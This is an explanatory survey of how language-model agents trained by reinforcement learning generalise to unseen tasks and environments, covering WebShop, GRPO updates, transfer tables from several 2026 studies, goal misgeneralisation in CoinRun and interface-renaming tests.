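# Generalisation and memorisation in reinforcement learning of language-model agents

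## How agents are trained by reinforcement learning and what counts as an unseen task

A language-model agent is a large language model that acts in an environment over several turns. On each turn it reads what the environment shows and issues a command, and it continues until it finishes the task or runs out of turns. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training procedure makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use this method to train agents that shop, search the web or repair software.

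Success on the training tasks often rises steeply, while success on other tasks usually rises much less and sometimes falls. A single success rate is not enough to determine whether an agent has learned a real but narrow skill or depends on details of the tasks and commands it practised with. Most controlled experiments on this question use models of about 1 to 9 billion parameters, so their numbers may not hold for the largest systems.

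### A web shop as an example

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a simulated online store that agent researchers still use. It contains 1.18 million products from Amazon and comes with 12,087 shopping instructions written by crowd workers. The store is the environment, and each instruction sets one task. One instruction asks for black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, have puffy soles and cost less than 90 dollars. The agent sees one page at a time. It can only type a query on the search page, and on every other page it can only click something, such as a product, a size or the "Buy" button.

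A rollout is one complete attempt, from the instruction to the purchase. Yao and colleagues show two rollouts for an instruction that asks for white blackout shades, 66 inches by 66. In eight actions, a human shopper searched, opened a product, went back, searched again with the shorter query "66 x 66 blackout shades", opened another product, picked the size and the colour, and bought it. Their trained agent searched for shades 65 inches wide, opened a product and bought it without choosing any options.

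Buying ends the rollout, and the environment then computes a reward between 0 and 1:

reward = type match × (attributes matched + options matched + 1 if the price is within the limit) ÷ (attributes required + options required + 1)

For the sneakers, the denominator is 4: two attributes (waterproof, soft sole), one option (the colour) and the price. A shoe that meets every requirement except colour therefore earns 3/4. The type match lowers the reward for the wrong kind of product, such as butter instead of plant-based meat, even if both are "cruelty-free". In the shades example, the human earned 1.0 and the agent 0.2.

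Yao and colleagues count a rollout as a success only if the reward is exactly 1, so buying the sneakers in the wrong colour is a failure. Their reinforcement learning raised the average reward from 59.9 to 62.4 out of 100, but the success rate fell slightly, from 29.1% to 28.7%. After this training, the agent bought sooner and was worse at choosing options.

### Learning from recorded rollouts

An agent must succeed at least occasionally for reinforcement learning to improve it. When Yao and colleagues used reinforcement learning without first training their agent to imitate human shoppers, it did worse than a fixed rule that pastes the instruction into the search box and buys the first result. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, had the same problem with a far stronger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory, its success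 rate stayed near zero even after long reinforcement learning, so they had to train it on expert demonstrations first.

Training on such demonstrations is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It raises the probability of each action in a recorded rollout, given everything that came before it. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which a strong teacher model acts in the environment and the target model learns to imitate it, often after the developers have filtered the rollouts. A model can also supply its own examples. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) describes a WebShop data set built this way from 1,920 tasks, with another 500 set aside for the test. The data set keeps only rollouts with the full score, 497 from Qwen3.5-4B and 567 from Qwen3.5-9B.

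### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) for mathematics problems. GRPO trains an agent on its own fresh attempts. The older standard method, proximal policy optimisation, also trains a second model of similar size to predict how much reward to expect, which takes a lot of memory and computation. GRPO drops the second model and compares several attempts at the same task with one another.

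A round of training begins with a batch of tasks. The current model attempts each of them several times: 64 times in *DeepSeekMath*, eight in the agent experiments of Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*. A verifier, the program or model that judges the outcome, gives every rollout a reward. The trainer then computes an advantage for each rollout *i* in the group:

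Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) ÷ std(R)

Here Rᵢ is the reward of that rollout, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all rollouts of the same task. Suppose the agent tries to buy the sneakers eight times and succeeds twice, and the verifier gives 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero, so the total for the two successes is equal in size to the total for the six failures.

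The trainer then updates the model, assigning every action in a rollout the advantage of the whole rollout. This makes the actions of the two successful attempts more likely and those of the six failed attempts less likely, whatever each action contributed. A pointless detour on the way to a correct purchase gets the same +1.73 as the decisive click, and a good query at the start of a failed attempt gets −0.58. Such errors tend to cancel only over many rollouts.

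Two devices keep the steps small. For each action the trainer computes a ratio ρ, the action's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that produced the rollout, and it maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

With ε at 0.2, for example, making an action from a successful rollout more likely stops improving the training objective once the action is 1.2 times as likely as before. The other device is a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference copy, multiplied by a weight β. *DeepSeekMath* sets β at 0.04. Many later projects leave the penalty out. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) gives the usual reason: the penalty guards against drifting to outputs that a learned reward model scores inaccurately, and a rule-based verifier does not have that weakness. After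 the update, the trainer discards the old rollouts and samples new ones.

*DeepSeekMath* also compares GRPO with SFT by writing both updates as sums of terms, each a coefficient times the direction of parameter change that makes an output more likely. SFT takes its outputs from a fixed dataset and always uses a coefficient of 1, while GRPO samples outputs from the current model and can give them negative coefficients, so the model also learns from failures.

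*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* objects to dividing by the standard deviation because this gives extra weight to tasks that are nearly always solved or nearly always failed. It proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate that for right-or-wrong rewards, the update from one group is the contrast between its successes and its failures, multiplied by the standard deviation under GRPO and by its square under Dr. GRPO. A group with one success in eight therefore counts 66% as much as an evenly split group under GRPO, and 44% as much under Dr. GRPO. Under both methods, an evenly split group gets the most weight, and a group in which all rollouts succeed or all fail produces no update.

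### How far a test can lie from training

This procedure uses only tasks in the training set. Whether the agent also improves on other tasks has to be tested, and the answer depends on how much they differ from the training tasks.

The test closest to training uses new tasks of the same kind. Yao and colleagues randomly split their instructions into 10,587 for training, 1,000 for development and 500 for testing. The agent has not seen the test instructions in training, but they come from the same pool and cover the same categories of goods in the same store. Yao and colleagues note that splitting the instructions by product category could make the test harder. An agent trained on furniture, for instance, would then have to shop for food.

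A harder task in the same environment differs somewhat more from the training tasks. Xi and colleagues sorted the tasks of five environments into easy and hard according to how well an untrained 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, did over eight attempts at each. In WebShop, that model scored 44.1 on the easy test tasks and 17.4 on the hard ones. They could then train on the easy tasks alone and test on the hard ones. Because the split is based on that model's performance, it may not match what a person would find difficult.

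Researchers can also keep the task and change the interface, that is, the names and formats of the commands and observations. Gu and colleagues replace only the name of an action, using a synonym or a meaningless symbol, and leave its written description, its effect and the task unchanged. Where the agent used to type "search[red shoes]", it might now have to type "find[red shoes]", or a made-up code word in place of "search". An agent that reads the instructions should perform almost as well as before.

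A new environment, with its own observations, actions and rules, is the furthest from the training tasks. Liu and colleagues define this test as one in which no environment is used for both training and evaluation. They train an agent in one of WebShop, SciWorld, the household simulation ALFWorld and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and test it in the other three. For example, an agent that has learned to filter products by price in WebShop is tested in Sokoban, where it must avoid pushing boxes into corners.

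The boundaries are not sharp. Yao and colleagues also tested their agents, without further training, on the real Amazon and eBay sites, where the products and the search engine differ but the task is still shopping. On Amazon, the agent trained with reinforcement learning succeeded on 25% of 100 instructions, close to its rate in the simulation. Liu and colleagues would class a move from one shop to another as "in-domain" generalisation, and they point out that much of the published evidence that reinforcement learning generalises is of this kind. A claim that an agent generalises therefore means little without knowing how much the new tasks differ from the training tasks.

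Research on game-playing agents has a common notation for this. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) calls whatever fixes a particular task its context, such as the random seed that generates a game level or the instruction given to an agent in a web shop. The experimenter picks one set of contexts for training and another for testing. The two sets may come from the same distribution, as in the random split of WebShop, or from different ones. "Zero-shot" means the agent gets no training on the test set.

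### Generalisation gap and transfer gain

Two easily confused numbers summarise such a test. Both use held-out success, which is the success rate on tasks or environments that played no part in training. The generalisation gap is training success minus held-out success for the same model at the same point in training. The transfer gain is held-out success after training minus held-out success before it.

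An agent might have a 30% success rate on both training and held-out tasks before training, then reach 90% on the training tasks and 45% on the held-out ones. The gap between the two final rates is 45 points. The transfer gain, which is the improvement on held-out tasks, is 15 points, a quarter of the 60-point improvement on training tasks. A weaker training run might take another copy of the agent from 30% to 50% on the training tasks and from 30% to 45% on the held-out ones. Its gap would be only 5 points, but the two agents would be equally good on unseen tasks.

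The gap between training and unseen tasks also depends on the model's scores before training. If a model starts at 60% on the training tasks and 30% on the unseen ones, and training raises both by 30 points, the gap stays at 30 points even though all of the gain carried over. Starting scores matter most when the test is a new environment. In Xi and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 67.0 in the grid world BabyAI and 31.2 in the question-answering environment SearchQA before any agent training, so a raw gap between the two would mostly reflect that difference. Xi and colleagues therefore report changes from the untrained model, with one figure for the environment the agent trained in and another, in effect a transfer gain, averaged over the environments it had never seen.

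Kirk and colleagues are wary of the gap for a similar reason. An agent that acts at random has a gap of about zero, since it does equally badly everywhere. They recommend judging methods by test performance first and using the gap as a supplement, for example to choose between methods that do about equally well, or where a user needs assurance that an agent will perform in deployment much as it did in training. The transfer gain also leaves out how much the agent improved on the training tasks. A 15-point gain on unseen tasks is excellent if the agent gained 20 points on the training tasks, but poor if it gained 60. Readers need all four success rates to see what happened, from before and after training on both sets of tasks.

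### What game levels showed about training sets

For years, researchers hardly measured generalisation in reinforcement learning. Much of deep reinforcement learning was developed using benchmarks such as the Atari games, where, as Kirk and colleagues note, researchers tested an agent in exactly the environment it had trained in.

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two. They wrote CoinRun, a platform game in which a character must get from the far left of a level to a coin at the far right without hitting an obstacle. A program generates each level from a seed, so the supply is practically endless. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one more agent on an unlimited stream of levels, then tested them all on new levels from the same generator. The table gives the percentage of levels solved, averaged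 over five runs, for a small three-layer network and a deeper one.

| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

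When trained on 100 levels, both networks completed nearly all of them but failed a third of the new levels. The small network overfitted substantially with fewer than 4,000 training levels and still noticeably with 16,000. The gap between its success rates on training and new levels fell from about 33 points with 100 training levels to under 2 with 16,000, but a third of that drop came from lower success on the training levels. The deeper network needed fewer training levels to do well on new ones.

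A year later, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) repeated the exercise with Procgen, a suite of 16 such games, and training sets of up to 100,000 levels. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. In some games the gap was small because the agents did poorly in training as well.

These counts do not apply to language models, because the game agents were small networks that learned from pixels, whereas a language model has already learned what a sneaker is and what "Buy" means before its first rollout. The experimental design still applies, as does the warning that an agent with a high training score can still fail often on levels it has not seen.

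### What memorisation can mean

When an agent succeeds less often on held-out tasks than on training tasks, researchers usually call the problem memorisation, meaning success that depends on details of the training tasks or their interface and disappears when those details change. They use the word for at least three different things, and a test that detects one can miss the others.

An agent may recall the solution of a particular task. In the Procgen study, Cobbe and colleagues had agents play a fixed sequence of levels, which is roughly how Atari training works. In most of the games, the agents became competent over the first several levels. Tests with the levels in shuffled order showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. The equivalent in a web shop would be an agent that links one instruction to one product page, and testing it on new instructions is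 enough to reveal this.

Reliance on the interface is harder to detect, because new instructions don't change the interface. An agent may have learned to rely on the word "search" and the exact format of the command, while largely ignoring the description of what the command does. Gu and colleagues call this an interface shortcut and contrast it with semantic learning, in which the agent chooses a tool based on the tool's function. The two can produce identical scores on the original interface. They observe that agents with the shortcut may keep issuing the old commands after the names change, even though those commands no longer exist.

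The remaining possibility is a strategy that is right in one environment and wrong in another. It involves no recall of particular tasks, and some researchers would not call it memorisation. In CoinRun, again the clearest example, the coin always sits at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "run to the right" earn the same reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that when the experimenters moved the coin to a random place, the trained agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. A test on new levels from the ordinary generator could not have revealed this, because the coin is at the end of those levels too. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports the same failure and a simple remedy. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to collect it wherever it was.

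Xi and colleagues suspect something similar in a language-model agent. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and WebShop does not. Training in BabyAI raised their 7-billion-parameter model's score there from 67.0 to 88.8 but lowered its WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. They conclude from its rollouts that the model had come to depend on the list. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training without the list, and it does not easily explain why the 3-billion-parameter model's WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after the same training.

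## How much of the training gain reaches unseen tasks

The share of a training gain that carries over to unseen tasks depends mainly on whether those tasks belong to the environment the agent trained in. Most of the gain usually carries over to unseen tasks in the same environment. In a new environment, the gain is often only a few points, and in some experiments it is negative.

The most detailed measurements come from Xi and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO in five text environments. Besides WebShop, ALFWorld and BabyAI, they used SearchQA, where the agent answers factual questions using a search engine, and TextCraft, where it makes Minecraft items by gathering and combining ingredients. The training sets range from 444 tasks in TextCraft to 4,000 in SearchQA, and the test sets from 90 to 400. Each agent attempts every test task eight times,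 with at most 20 turns per attempt, and its score is the average over all attempts. WebShop and BabyAI give partial credit, so their scores are not strict success rates.

### Harder tasks in the same environment

Xi and colleagues trained one copy of each model only on the easy tasks of an environment and another only on the hard ones. The table gives the 7B model's scores on the hard test tasks.

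| Environment | Before training | After training on easy tasks | After training on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

In WebShop, training only on easy tasks raised the score on hard tasks by 60.1 points, which is 94% of the 64.0-point gain from training on the hard tasks themselves. This share is about as high in ALFWorld and BabyAI, but it is only 76% in TextCraft and 64% in SearchQA.

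Sorting the tasks by the untrained 7B model's results could inflate these gains a little. Some tasks may have been classed as hard only because the model had bad luck in the sorting attempts, which would make its score before training too low. But the 3B model, whose results were not used in the sorting, gained even more (64.7 points) on the hard WebShop tasks after training on the easy ones, so luck in the sorting cannot account for much of the gain.

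Much of the transferred skill is probably knowing how to get around the environment, which easy and hard tasks both require. After training on the easy BabyAI tasks, the 3B model needed 4.2 turns per attempt on average instead of 10.8, and it wrote 161 tokens instead of 625. In an example rollout from Xi and colleagues, the untrained agent wanders before finding the object it was told to go to, while the trained agent takes the shortest path.

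In their results, training on easy tasks before hard ones has the highest overall score in five of the ten combinations of model and environment, which only partly supports their claim that this order works best in most cases.

### From one environment to another

In the second experiment, Xi and colleagues trained each model on all the training tasks in one environment and tested it in all five environments. These are the 7B model's scores, with the training environment in bold.

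| Trained in | ALFWorld | BabyAI | SearchQA | TextCraft | WebShop | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.56 | 67.00 | 31.19 | 33.63 | 28.59 | – |
| ALFWorld | **92.00** | 72.91 | 29.59 | 36.13 | 34.31 | +3.13 |
| BabyAI | 28.13 | **88.79** | 29.41 | 39.25 | 10.25 | −3.23 |
| SearchQA | 16.75 | 80.33 | **46.12** | 35.25 | 47.07 | +5.91 |
| TextCraft | 31.50 | 77.95 | 32.19 | **80.88** | 38.30 | +6.65 |
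| WebShop | 24.13 | 79.21 | 33.28 | 40.75 | **86.50** | +4.75 |

On average, the 7B model gained about 41 points in the environment where it trained and 3.44 points in the others, about one-twelfth as much. The 3B model gained about 51 points in its training environment and 3.32 in the others.

Scores rose in 15 of the 20 pairs of different training and test environments, but the average gain is small. More than 60% of the total net gain comes from the four agents tested in BabyAI, and the average change over the other 16 pairs is 1.65 points. Xi and colleagues think BabyAI and TextCraft are easy to transfer to because they require little background knowledge. They attribute the much greater difficulty of transferring to ALFWorld to its feedback, because it returns "Nothing happens." after every invalid command, which does not help the agent correct itself.

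Training in SearchQA produces the largest gain in a new environment, raising the WebShop score from 28.59 to 47.07. Both environments involve searching, and the rollouts suggest that the agent learned how to choose search terms. The untrained model tends to paste the whole shopping instruction into the search box and then picks the wrong kind of item. After training in SearchQA, it searches for the key details. Not all training teaches this. On one SearchQA question, an agent trained in ALFWorld repeated nearly the same search until it failed.

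The largest loss is also on WebShop, where the score fell from 28.59 to 10.25 after BabyAI training, though the 3B model showed no similar drop. In 6 of the 20 pairs, one model size gained and the other lost, so one model's result on a pair is a poor guide to another's. The abstract of the paper's ICML 2026 version, *Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, describes transfer to new environments as "unstable", which fits the table better than the earlier version's "weaker".

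Xi and colleagues had GPT-5-mini sort the agents' failed rollouts into eight types. One type is confirmation bias, in which the agent decides too early that it has the answer and stops checking. It makes up more than 10% of failures in every environment, whether or not the agent trained there. Other types depend on where the agent trained. In WebShop, contradictory behaviour, such as forgetting results or repeating completed steps, makes up 4.3% of failures for agents trained there and 21.9% for agents trained elsewhere. Agents trained elsewhere also fail far more often, so the difference in how often this behaviour occurs is larger than the two percentages suggest. In SearchQA, guessing without evidence makes up 23.8% of failures for agents trained there and 21.2% for agents trained elsewhere, so training there evidently did not eliminate it.

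### A second experiment, in which success elsewhere falls

Liu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in ALFWorld, WebShop, Sokoban and SciWorld, and mostly found that performance fell. The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop and SciWorld, which would have left no room to observe a fall, so they prepared two starting checkpoints. V1 had 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop, which raised its success rate there to 34.4%. V2 had supervised fine-tuning on expert demonstrations from SciWorld, mixed with a smaller number of V1's rollouts from ALFWorld and WebShop.

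They trained each checkpoint with GRPO in one environment for 150 steps, with eight rollouts per task. The reward was 10 for success and 0 for failure, minus 0.1 for an invalid action. They repeated every run with three random seeds and averaged the success rates of the last four saved checkpoints. The table gives success rates in per cent, again with the training environment in bold. It omits SciWorld for agents trained from V1, because success there stayed near zero.

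| Start | Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | No further training | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| V1 | ALFWorld | **73.0** | 15.2 | 14.0 | – |
| V1 | WebShop | 10.8 | **58.0** | 12.8 | – |
| V1 | Sokoban | 20.5 | 15.0 | **48.5** | – |
| V2 | No further training | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| V2 | ALFWorld | **82.5** | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| V2 | WebShop | 17.0 | **67.0** | 9.0 | 13.8 |
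| V2 | Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | **49.8** | 13.0 |
| V2 | SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | **38.2** |

When agents were tested in a different environment from the one they trained in, success fell in 16 of 18 cases and rose by only 1.5 and 0.3 points in the other two. Agents that started from V1 gained about 36 points where they trained and lost 9.5 elsewhere. Agents that started from V2 also gained about 36 points, but lost an average of 4.4 elsewhere. For WebShop after ALFWorld training, another table in the same paper gives 10.8 and 17.8 instead of 15.2 and 30.5, but success fell with either pair of numbers.

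These losses do not always grow with the gain in the training environment. When Liu and colleagues continued training in Sokoban from V1 for another 150 steps, the gain in Sokoban nearly doubled. Over the same steps, success in ALFWorld fell only from 20.5% to 19.2% and success in WebShop rose from 15.0% to 15.8%, so nearly all of the loss had come in the first half of training.

### Why the two experiments may disagree

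The two teams used different models, starting points, environments and scoring rules. Nobody has tested these differences one at a time, so any explanation of why the results differ in sign is partly conjecture.

The choice of environments surely matters. BabyAI contributes most of the average gain in the first experiment and does not appear in the second. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports similarly uneven results for a 4-billion-parameter model trained in six social and negotiation environments. On average, training in a job-interview negotiation raised scores in the other five by 0.026, while training in the Calendar environment lowered them by 0.060. *LatentGym* (2026), whose environments include games such as Hangman and Number Guessing, reports more uniform results. A model trained in any three of four environments beat the untrained model in the fourth,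 by 14% on average. Each LatentGym environment presents a series of tasks that share a hidden regularity, so a held-out environment may be more like the training environments than Sokoban is like a web shop.

Still, the environments cannot be the whole explanation, because the two experiments disagree even on transfer from ALFWorld to WebShop, which both tested. After training in ALFWorld, Xi and colleagues' 7B model improved its WebShop score from 28.59 to 34.31, whereas both of Liu and colleagues' Llama checkpoints succeeded less often in WebShop. After training in WebShop, all three models got worse at ALFWorld. Part of the disagreement may come from scoring. Xi and colleagues count partial credit in WebShop, while Liu and colleagues count only complete successes, and in the original WebShop experiment reinforcement learning raised the average reward but slightly lowered the success rate.

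Earlier training probably accounts for more. The two largest falls in the second experiment, 19.2 and 19.4 points, were in WebShop for agents that started from V1, which had just learned to use WebShop. The original Llama model almost never succeeded there, so an agent at 15% has lost much of a recent gain but is still better than the original. The Qwen models had no such recent gains to lose. But earlier training does not explain every fall. V1 had no training in ALFWorld, and its success there dropped from 25.8% to 10.8% after further training in WebShop. The section on forgetting covers how reinforcement learning erases earlier skills and how supervised fine-tuning affects this.

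Part of the first experiment's transfer gain may also come from learning the format, which is to think briefly, issue one command the environment accepts, and read the reply. A model without agent training can learn this in one environment and benefit in many. V1 and V2 already had agent training, so further training could teach them little about the format. V1 needed only 20 steps to go from almost no success in WebShop to 34.4%, which fits this idea because 20 steps is little time to learn much about shopping. This is conjecture, and testing it would require counting invalid commands in each environment before and after training.

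*Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) shows how well habits of this kind can transfer to unseen tasks. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO on 45 tasks in which the model writes code to control a robot. Success rose from 37.8% to 71.1% on those tasks and from 18.8% to 44.1% on unseen ones, so the gain on unseen tasks was about three quarters of the gain on training tasks. Training mainly changed how the model used the interface. Afterwards, it wrote one block of code at a time and read the result before writing the next. All the tasks share that interface, so transfer between them is much easier than transfer from WebShop to Sokoban.

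Habits learned in training can also hurt performance on other tasks. In *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (2026), agents that learned ALFWorld from a teacher model trained by reinforcement learning then did worse on the τ² benchmark, which tests customer-service agents. The paper attributes most of the loss to habits specific to ALFWorld, such as how agents obtain information there.

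The remaining factor is the base model. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on mathematics with GRPO and tested them on other subjects. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B lost 1.81 points on those subjects, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 1.41, so changing the base model can turn a gain on other subjects into a loss. Because the Llama model was the one that gained, the agent experiments don't justify concluding that Llama models transfer badly.

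### The same pattern in single-turn reasoning

Mismatched commands between environments cannot be the only obstacle to transfer, because Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern on problems that a model answers in one go. They compared 18 open models trained by reinforcement learning, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, each with the model it was trained from. The 16 benchmarks covered mathematics, programming and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, such as questions on law, medicine and finance. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the subjects a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others.

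These averages depend heavily on two of the 18 models, both from the Absolute Zero Reasoner series, which gained 30.1 and 25.0 points in the subject they were trained on. Without them, the average change is about −0.2 points in the trained subjects and −3.7 points in the other subjects. The models also differ in their data, algorithms and training settings.

Hu and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison. They trained three copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with identical settings, each on 40,000 problems from one of the three areas. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.13 points in mathematics and lost 1.81 points elsewhere, as mentioned above. DAPO, a newer algorithm, gave a similar result, with a gain of 3.96 points and a loss of 1.27. The gap between the change in mathematics and the change elsewhere widened during training and levelled off after one pass through the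 data.

The loss varied by subject. Training on mathematics also improved programming but lowered accuracy on the knowledge-intensive questions. The copy trained on knowledge-intensive problems improved in mathematics but got worse on the knowledge-intensive benchmarks, although its reward had risen by 71% during training. The benchmarks and the training problems come from different datasets, so tasks that share a label may have little in common.

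Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to similarity of reasoning. They had GPT-4o label the steps in written solutions by type, such as planning or checking, and found that the mix of steps in mathematics is closer to the mix in programming than to the mix in knowledge-intensive work. This fits the transfer from mathematics to programming. But their measure of the distance between two domains is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain why training on knowledge-intensive problems helps with mathematics while training on mathematics does not help with knowledge-intensive problems.

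They also conclude that larger models do not generalise better. The evidence is thin because it comes from only four model families, and in one of them the larger version was built on a different base model.

### A planning model that fails completely in new domains

The trained models in the experiments so far kept at least some of their ability on unfamiliar tasks, but *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues, 2026) reports a case with no success at all. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B to write plans in a formal language. A domain file lists the possible actions and the conditions each requires, and a problem file gives a starting state and a goal. The domains include ferrying cars and stacking blocks. The model writes the whole plan at once, and a program called VAL checks whether every action is possible and whether the plan reaches the goal.

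The data came from ten domains, with 4,000 problems each for training and validation. After supervised fine-tuning, the model produced a valid plan for 82.9% of 1,000 new problems from the same ten domains. For a second version, Belcamino and colleagues stopped the supervised training early and continued with GRPO, using VAL as the verifier. This version reached 78.1%. Neither model produced a valid plan for any of the 500 problems from Rover and Briefcase, two domains absent from the training data.

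The failed plans usually followed the syntax and seldom used an action whose conditions were not met, but they looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. The models could therefore apply the rules of an unfamiliar domain to some extent, but could not plan in it. GRPO's small reward of 0.1 for executable plans that missed the goal cannot be the main cause of this wandering, because the supervised model failed in the same way without any reward.

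Belcamino and colleagues also trained one model on problems in which arbitrary symbols replaced all meaningful names, and another on plans in a more compact notation. The models reached 71.4% and 72.2%, respectively, in the familiar domains, and both again scored 0% in the new ones. Removing the meaningful names made the familiar domains harder to learn but did not lead the model to learn a method that works across domains.

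Zero successes out of 500 means that the true success rate in Rover and Briefcase is very likely below 1%, but two domains provide only limited evidence about new domains in general. The paper also gives no score for the untrained model in those domains, so the result shows that training produced no usable planning ability there, but not whether it destroyed any. The model is small and the score gives no credit for partial progress, so the complete failure may not extend to larger planners.

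### What a test of 78 questions can establish

A memory experiment has the opposite problem, because it is unclear whether its gain on unseen tasks is real. In *Supersede*, Patel (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to keep track of facts that change. The agent reads a series of conversations one at a time and can carry over only short notes, limited to 300 characters in the main tests. It then answers a question about the current facts. In one training example, a user settles in Chicago, talks about a trip and a new book, mentions moving to Atlanta, and then talks about a desk, the weather and a recipe. The agent is asked where the user lives now.

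GRPO training raised the average reward on 2,000 program-generated examples from 0.66 to 0.97. Training stopped at step 175, after ten consecutive batches in which all rollouts of the same task got the same reward, leaving no training signal for GRPO. The held-out test used 78 questions about real conversations from the LongMemEval benchmark.

| Training step | Correct answers out of 78 | Accuracy |
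|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 9.0% |
| 50 | 7 | 9.0% |
| 100 | 7 | 9.0% |
| 150 | 10 | 12.8% |
| 175 | 13 | 16.7% |

Accuracy on the unseen questions nearly doubled, but the gain of 7.7 points is only a quarter of the 31-point gain in training and amounts to six more correct answers. If the 78 questions are a random sample of such questions, the 95% confidence intervals for the untrained model (about 4% to 17%) and the trained model (about 10% to 26%) overlap considerably.

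Both models answered the same questions, so they can be compared more sharply, question by question. This comparison depends on how many questions the trained model gained and how many it lost, but Patel gives only the totals. If the trained model gained six and lost none, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The probability is 7% if it gained seven and lost one, and 11% if it gained eight and lost two. The result therefore passes the usual 5% threshold only if the trained model still correctly answered every question that the untrained model had got right. Reliably detecting a rise from 9.0% to 16.7% with two independent samples would take roughly 290 questions in each.

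Patel acknowledges that the gain is not statistically established but points to the shape of the curve, which is flat up to step 100 and rises once the training reward is close to its maximum. This is some evidence of real learning, but the checkpoints are not independent evidence because they come from one training run and were tested on the same 78 questions. A second run with another random seed could give a different result, even on a much larger test.

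The same caution applies to small score changes in the larger tables. Xi and colleagues test on 90 tasks in BabyAI, 100 in TextCraft and 200 each in WebShop and ALFWorld. Running each task eight times reduces the noise from the agent's randomness, but not the noise from testing on few tasks. In 7 of their 20 pairs of different training and test environments, the 7B model's score changed by less than 2.5 points, which could easily be noise. The 18-point fall on WebShop after BabyAI training is too large for the choice of test tasks to explain.

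## Tests that change the interface but not the task

When an agent scores low in a new environment, we can't tell from the score why it failed, because the goals, rules and commands all changed at once. Perturbation tests change one of these and hold the rest fixed. The simplest test only renames the agent's actions and keeps their descriptions, so an agent that reads the descriptions should score about as well as before. If an agent's score collapses, it had probably learned to produce particular words at particular moments.

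### How PIPE renames an agent's actions

Gu and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure called PIPE (Perturb Interface Protocol for Evaluation). A small program between the agent and the environment replaces the action names in the agent's instructions and in everything the environment later shows. It translates the agent's commands back before passing them on, so the environment runs unchanged. The program rejects the old names, so an agent that types "click" after the change gets the reply "Invalid Action: click. Use press instead."

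Every environment gets two rewrites. One uses synonyms. In WebShop "search" becomes "find" and "click" becomes "press", and in ALFWorld "go to" becomes "navigate to". Several reviewers independently checked that each synonym kept the meaning and didn't make the action easier or harder to use. The other uses meaningless symbols. ALFWorld's 13 commands become z1 to z13, and the agent can learn what z4 does only from its description.

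The result for one agent in one environment is a score difference:

Δ = (s₁ + s₂) ÷ 2 − s₀

Here s₀ is the score with the original names, s₁ the score with synonyms and s₂ the score with symbols. A negative Δ means the agent did worse with new names. AgentLM-14b, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on recorded rollouts, scored 61.2 in WebShop with the original names, 4.44 with synonyms and 3.08 with symbols. Its Δ is (4.44 + 3.08)/2 − 61.2, or about −57.4.

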